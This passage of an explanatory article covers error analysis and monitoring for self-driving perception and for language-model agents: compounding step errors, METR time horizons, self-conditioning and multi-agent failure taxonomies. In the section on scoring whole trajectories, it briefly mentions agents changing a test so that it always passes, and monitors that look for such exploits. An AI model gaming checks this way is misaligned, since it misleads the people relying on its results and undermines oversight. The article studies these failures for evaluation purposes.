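- C is an object's label. H is the length of its stored history, an extra function that the engineer would have to add. The STPL software accepts such additions.
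- → means "if ... then", and ∧ means "and".

The software would not have violated this formula in Tempe, because it never assigned the label "pedestrian" there. The requirement by Hekmatnejad and colleagues applies to objects with any label. If the woman's track kept its number, the software would have violated that requirement no later than 3.8 seconds before impact.

The example formula is also too strict, because a pedestrian who walks out of view after half a second violates it. The engineer would have to add an exception for objects near the edge of the image, and perhaps another for people who walk behind a parked van.

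STPL can find such inconsistencies without labelled recordings, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues found mismatched labels in public datasets. But the logic relies on the ID numbers that the tracker assigns. If the tracker swaps the numbers of two pedestrians walking side by side, both may still satisfy the formula. Like a flicker assertion, STPL cannot reveal an object that the detector never reports.

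### Checking requirements while the car drives

STPL's software checks recordings after a drive. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that can check similar requirements while the perception software runs. The program stores only as many frames as each requirement needs.

They tested two requirements in the CARLA simulator, with a common detector and tracker:

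- If the software reports an object with a confidence above 0.8 and the object is well inside the image, the previous frame must contain the same object with a confidence above 0.7.
- An object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30 percent.

The test scenes included a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset and a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly stepping out. Balakrishnan and colleagues report how long the checks took but not how many errors they found. Each check took about 7 microseconds with two objects and about 600 microseconds with ten, which is negligible for a car that processes ten frames a second. But doubling the number of objects from five to ten made the checks roughly 30 to 40 times slower, so they could become too slow at a busy crossing.

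The first requirement could also cause false alarms. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image and the detector immediately finds her with high confidence, this correct detection would violate the requirement because the previous frame does not contain her. The check can also miss errors, because it starts from objects in the current frame and so raises no alarm while an object is missing.

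Checking an arbitrary STPL formula can also take impractically long, particularly if the formula compares several stored times. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted set of formulas that a program can check efficiently. The pedestrian formula is in this set because it stores only one time.

Temporal logic also provides no way to choose a limit such as "one second". A team could calculate the limit with MoSAFE and then use a monitor to find violations, but checking MoSAFE's limit of 19 missed frames requires knowing when the detector has missed the vehicle. Labels provide this information for a recording, while a monitor in a moving car would need another source, such as radar.

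### The cost of models and data

MoSAFE requires a separate model for each type of situation. Besides the stopped vehicle, Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled a slower vehicle merging ahead, a leading vehicle braking hard, waiting behind a stopped vehicle, following at a steady speed, and giving way at an intersection with stop signs. In some of these, the useful limit was on consecutive errors, or on errors at the very start, instead of on the total number of errors. They did not model steering errors, so the method does not yet cover a car that switches back and forth between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

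Each model also needs updating when the tracker, planner or brakes change, but one model can cover a range of speeds and distances and every sequence within a pattern. The 500 simulation runs for the check took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer. Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that a search through random error sequences would have needed many times more, but they did not run one for comparison.

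The backward analysis needs components whose inputs and outputs people can understand. If the planner is a neural network, an analyst generally cannot derive which sequences of missed detections would make it stop braking. End-to-end systems are even harder to analyze because their parts exchange long lists of numbers with no clear meaning to people. Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave these systems to future work. A team can still feed chosen error sequences into a learned planner in a simulator and count collisions, as Piazzoni and colleagues did with Apollo. This can reveal dangerous patterns but cannot show that all the others are safe.

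The linking expression needed only 1,546 test frames, but it relied on the independence assumption. Counting patterns directly avoids that assumption but requires much more data when the patterns are rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that a pattern occurs in fewer than one approach in 100,000, a team would need about 300,000 approaches in which it never occurs. At one approach every 500 metres, that is 150,000 kilometres of driving. The team would also need enough approaches in rain, in darkness and with unusual vehicles to test each condition separately. Simulated images could add rare cases, but only if the detector makes the same errors on them as on real images.

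The resulting limits fit into existing standards. ISO 21448 covers analysis of the vehicle and its software, and the permitted rate of an error pattern becomes a requirement for the detector. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, covers how to show that a component meets such requirements and that the test data are complete enough.

Few published applications of this whole chain seem to exist, even from 2025 and 2026. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same stopped-car limits as *The missing link*. This suggests the idea is spreading among researchers, but it is not evidence that a manufacturer has used it to approve a car.

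## Single-step and whole-task failures of language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to carry out a task over many steps, such as fixing software or booking a trip. Like a driving system, it works in a closed loop, because each action changes what it reads next. Researchers can judge each step on its own or judge the agent trajectory, the full series of steps on one task, and the two approaches can give opposite results.

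### How an error stays in the context

An agent repeats four actions until it decides that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or cost:

1. The model reads its context, which contains the task, its own earlier messages and the results of earlier steps.
2. It decides on the next action and writes a request for it.
3. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, carries out the request with a tool, such as a search engine or a command line.
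4. The scaffold adds the result to the context, and the model reads it in the next cycle.

The context is the agent's memory, much as a track is a car's memory of a pedestrian. Suppose a customer asks an agent to order parts by "06/05", meaning 6 May. The agent reads this as 5 June and writes "deadline: 5 June" in its plan. Even if every later step follows the plan, the parts will arrive too late.

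The customer's message is still in the context, so the agent may notice the mistake. During a long run, though, a scaffold may replace older text with a summary to save space. If the summary keeps the plan but drops the message, the agent loses the evidence it could have used to correct the error.

### Acceptable steps with a bad outcome, and the reverse

Suppose an agent has to arrange a conference trip for no more than $1,000, and none of the bookings are refundable.

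| Step | Booking | Price | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct flight | $450 | $390 with a connection |
| 2 | Three nights in a hotel next to the venue | $435 | $360 half an hour away |
| 3 | Conference fee | $150 | None |

Each choice is reasonable, and a reviewer checking one booking at a time would probably accept all three, but together they cost $1,035.

*Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded Yet* (early 2024) reported a similar pattern in language models that steered several agents across a grid. The models never broke the rule that an agent may move only to a neighbouring cell. In 77 percent of the failures, the agents began to oscillate in one area of the map, like vehicles in a livelock. Nearly all the other failures came from very long detours.

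An agent can also recover from a bad step. Suppose an agent has to correct a program that charges sales tax twice. In its fourth step, it changes the wrong function. It then runs the program's tests, sees that the total is still wrong and undoes the change. In the next three steps, it finds the right function, corrects it and confirms that the tests pass. One of the nine steps was wrong, but the program now works. If each step were scored separately, this agent would get 89 percent and the booking agent 100 percent.

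The repair worked because the tests revealed the error and the agent could undo its change. If the agent had instead mistakenly emailed every customer, it could not have undone that step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that newer models were much better than an early version of GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating unsuccessful actions. The newer models still struggled when they got no clear feedback.

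### From 99 percent per step to 37 percent per task

If an agent gets each step right with a probability of 99 percent, the steps are independent and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 = 0.37

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate how long a task can be. If *p* is the success rate per step, the success rate for the whole task falls to *s* after

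ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent looks small in a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long.

If the agent notices and corrects half of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 61 percent. If it corrects nine in ten, the chance rises to 90 percent.

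Whether errors are independent also matters. Clustering harms a tracker, but it helps an agent whose task allows no repair, because the first error fails the run and later errors in the same run make no difference. Suppose 1,000 runs of 100 steps contain 1,000 wrong steps, or 1 percent. If the errors are independent, about 370 runs have none and succeed. If they all fall in 50 runs, with 20 in each, the other 950 runs succeed.

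### A half-life for agents

The research organisation METR tests how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures or estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against that time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time, so it describes the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent works on it.

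Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate would then fall like the radiation from a decaying substance:

success rate = (1/2)^(task length / half-life)

The half-life is the same as the 50 percent horizon. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25 percent chance of completing a two-day task. The ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon would always be

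ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

Ord points out that such a curve would arise if a task consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models' 80 percent horizons are generally a quarter to a sixth of their 50 percent horizons, so the early ratios were already below 0.32.

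The gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes. The ratio of the first to the second, in minutes, is 27 / 289 = 0.09. If the failure rate had been constant, the 80 percent horizon would have been 93 minutes.

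The ratio is uncertain because METR had few long tasks. METR (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for the 50 percent horizon on this original set of tasks. METR later found a modelling mistake, and correcting it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026). A 20 percent reduction would raise the ratio to 0.12 if the 80 percent horizon stayed the same, which is still far below 0.32.

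### Different tasks in one curve

A low ratio means that success falls slowly on long tasks compared with short ones. One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. To test this, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an additional parameter *k*:

success rate = exp(−(task length / *s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale. The risk of failure is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model. It was 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

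These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which he published in February 2026, concludes that the risk systematically declines. Opus 4.5 remained a puzzle, because its ratio of 0.09 would correspond to a *k* of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate of its *k* was similar to those for other agents. Hamilton's curve fits the data no better than METR's, but the two differ greatly at very high reliability, where Hamilton's gives a 99 percent horizon about a twentieth as long as METR's.

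Both curves compare different tasks, though, and nobody observed an agent at both minute 27 and minute 289 of the same task. Ord had noted in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks could make the risk seem to fall even if it was constant within each task.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that, at every task length, an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40 percent of tasks and 20 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is 80 percent at 28 minutes and 50 percent at about 5 hours and 16 minutes. The ratio of the first time to the second is 0.09, as for Opus 4.5, even though the risk of failure stays constant during each task.

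Tasks of similar length differ a lot in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Allowing for such differences can also change the estimated horizons. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80 percent horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten.

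The ratio for Opus 4.5 is therefore evidence against one constant failure rate for all tasks, but it cannot show how the risk changes within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that, for METR's type of curve, falling, constant and rising risks can all produce the same curve if the ratio is below 1/4.

### Repeated runs of the same task

METR runs each task several times, and Zhao uses these repeated runs to get more information. Suppose each task has its own difficulty *z*, and the success rate for a task of length *t* is exp(−*z* × *t*^*k*). The chance that two independent runs both succeed is then

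exp(−2 × *z* × *t*^*k*) = exp(−*z* × (2^(1/*k*) × *t*)^*k*)

Two successes on a task of length *t* are therefore as likely as one success on a task 2^(1/*k*) times as long. The factor is 2 if the risk is constant, 4 if *k* is 0.5 and 1.4 if *k* is 2. This comparison can be used to estimate *k* even when tasks differ in difficulty, provided long tasks have the same mix of difficulties as short ones.

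For the leading models, the median factor was about 1.3 in METR's original data and 1.4 in the newer data (calculated from Zhao's estimates). This points to a rising risk, the opposite of Hamilton's result, but the evidence varies between datasets. To exclude faults that affected a whole batch, Zhao made a stricter comparison using only runs from different batches. The 95 percent intervals excluded a constant or falling risk for all five leading models in the original data, but for only three of five in the newer data. In another analysis of the newer data, restricted to tasks that people had been timed on, the intervals did not exclude a constant or falling risk for any of the ten leading models.

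A factor below 2 can have another cause. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, two successes would be exactly as likely as one. The factor would then be 1, which in the formula corresponds to an extremely steep rise in risk, although the agent might just lack a skill that the failed tasks require. Zhao acknowledges that difficulty may grow faster than human time, and recommends testing agents on the same task at several lengths. The study is a one-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao reports checking.

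*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also claims that the risk of failure accelerates. It reports 61 percent reliability per step and projects 42 percent success on eight-step tasks. If steps were independent and one failed step ended the task, a 61 percent success rate per step would give only 2 percent success over eight steps, so the reported "reliability" cannot be a per-step success rate under those assumptions.

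### Errors that follow a model's own errors

Sinha and colleagues tested models on the same simple task at different lengths. They gave each model a dictionary that linked common words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had been a constant 99 percent per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69.

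The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting an addition as correct even if it started from a wrong total. If the total should be 40 but the model has 45, and the next number is 10, then 55 counts as correct. This score fell as the runs got longer, so the models were making new mistakes more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns and varied how many wrong answers it contained. They then measured accuracy at turn 100:

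- With no wrong answers in the record, smaller models still did worse than at the start, which suggests that a long context alone causes some errors. The largest models were almost perfect.
- With more wrong answers in the record, accuracy fell further, even for the largest models.

Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. This resembles the compounding errors of imitation learning, except that the unfamiliar situation here is the model's own text.

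Self-conditioning, in which mistakes in an agent's record make further mistakes more likely, cannot cause the first mistake. It therefore has no effect on the success rate when any mistake ruins the task. It matters when a task allows repair, because the agent becomes less reliable just when it needs to notice and correct an error.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because training rewarded these models for correct answers, or because the record left out their earlier reasoning. Showing other models only the most recent turns also helped, but this works only if the task does not depend on older information. Asking models to recheck the total had mixed results, because the checks filled up the context and sometimes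 introduced new arithmetic errors.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that 20 percent of the failures in GAIA, 33 percent in WebShop and 48 percent in ALFWorld resembled it. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because they searched for notes describing repeated mistakes, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because the same obstacle is still there.

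### Repeated steps and missed endings

MAST, a list of failure modes that Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, also includes repetition. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they annotated more than 1,600 runs of systems in which several agents work together and identified 14 failure modes. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes three groups of these modes: problems in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and missing or incorrect checks of the results.

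Two of the failure modes depend directly on the sequence of steps. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines "step repetition" as unnecessarily repeating completed steps without new context. An agent that is "unaware of termination" does not recognise that it has met the conditions for stopping, so it continues in unnecessary loops.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' list of failure modes to its own agents and reports 15.7 percent for repeated steps and 12.4 percent for missed stopping conditions. These are probably shares of all recorded failures rather than of runs, since repetition occurred in more than half of one model's runs. They are separate from Cemri and colleagues' own results, and *Maat* (2026) notes that those results give different percentages for individual modes in different versions of the paper.

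Repetition is not always a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found repetition in 71 percent of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59 percent of its failed ones. An agent that runs the same tests after every change has a good reason to repeat itself. Repetition is a problem when the agent keeps taking the same action although neither the situation nor the result changes.

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes 5 of 42 trials with one scaffold in which the command line temporarily stopped responding and the agents entered a loop, repeatedly reporting that they were stuck. One such message would have been harmless, but together they used a large amount of computation.

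Newer lists add failures that MAST does not cover. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that each have private information. One failure mode it lists is submitting a result while a request to another agent is still unanswered. The paper also argues that step repetition does not occur when each agent has its own context. That claim seems too strong, since a single agent can get stuck in a loop.

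*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one run because failures can have several interacting causes. It covers only runs that ended with a wrong answer, so it cannot show whether the same communication problems are common in successful runs.

### Looking for the decisive step

A developer cannot tell from a label such as "step repetition" where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the responsible agent and the decisive wrong step, and tested whether language models could identify both automatically. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent but 14.2 percent for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. The models used, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, are now old, so these results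 are weak evidence about current ones.

The task may also be hard because some runs have no single decisive step. A natural definition of the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition works well when one mistake ends the run immediately. In 2 of 27 neuroscience trials, for example, an agent used a command to stop other programs and accidentally shut itself down.

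Other runs do not fit the definition so well:

- **Several possible corrections:** In the booking example, either a cheaper flight or a cheaper hotel would have kept the trip within the budget. The definition picks the flight only because the agent booked it first.
- **Two fatal errors:** If a report uses the wrong year and the wrong currency, correcting either one still leaves a wrong report. No single step meets the definition.
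- **A long loop:** If an agent searches the same ten web pages for 200 steps, removing any one search changes almost nothing.

An agent may continue differently from the same context each time, so correcting a step changes only the run's probability of success. This makes it even harder to identify a decisive step. A developer could estimate the new probability by restarting the run many times from the corrected step. Testing every step of a 50-step run with 20 restarts each would take 1,000 partial runs. If one correction raised the chance of success from 10 to 60 percent and another raised it to 55 percent, reporting both would be more useful than calling one decisive.

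### Failure tables for agents

*Maat* contains something close to a failure table for agents, which pairs selected MAST failure modes with safeguards. Most of the safeguards check the work that one agent hands to another. For example, if an agent withholds information, a program can detect that a required field is empty. *Maat* presents the table as a conceptual overview and does not claim that its safeguards fully solve these problems. It does not report how often each failure occurs.

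Such checks work best when the error is visible in one message. In the booking example, every form could be complete and correct. An analyst can write rows that describe several steps, as with missed detections. The limits below are invented.

| Failure mode | Likely effect | What the occurrence rating counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats a failed command once | Usually none, because the fault may be temporary | Not needed |
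| Agent sends the same command at least three times with the same result | The agent wastes its budget and may never finish | Tasks with such a loop |
| Agent continues for more than five steps after completing the task | It may damage finished work | Tasks with such an overrun |
| Agent makes a purchase without adding up all known costs | The total may exceed the limit | Tasks with such a purchase |
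| Agent uses an unchecked value in an action that it cannot undo | It cannot repair the harm if the value is wrong | Tasks with such an action |

The second row is an error pattern like those for missed frames, and a program can easily check for it. A program could also check all eight of the tracker's states, but it can't check every case for an agent, whose context can contain almost any text. The table will therefore cover only patterns that someone has thought of.

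### Scoring whole trajectories

The simplest way to judge a whole run is to check its final result. This gives credit for repaired errors and catches the overspent budget, but it can miss when an agent gets a good result by unacceptable means, such as changing a test so that it always passes. METR uses programs and human reviewers to look for runs that exploit the scoring in this way. It also reports that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

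The neuroscience study also measures how an agent's solutions change during a task. It compares the agent's first solution with the one it submitted, and records "regret" when the submitted solution is worse than the agent's best earlier one. If an agent's solutions score 60, 80 and 70 points and it submits the last, it has improved on its first solution by 10 points but discarded the one that scored 80.

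An agent that succeeds once on a long task may not do so reliably, so repeated runs are needed to tell how dependable it is. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data which found that requiring four runs to succeed instead of one shortened the 50 percent horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4.

Developers can also monitor trajectories while an agent is working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) lists monitoring of whole trajectories among the safeguards the company added after limited internal use of a long-running model.

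Such a monitor has to react before the agent takes a step it cannot undo. In the booking example, the monitor would have to add the conference fee to the flight and hotel prices before the agent paid for the hotel. After that payment, the trip could no longer cost less than $1,000.
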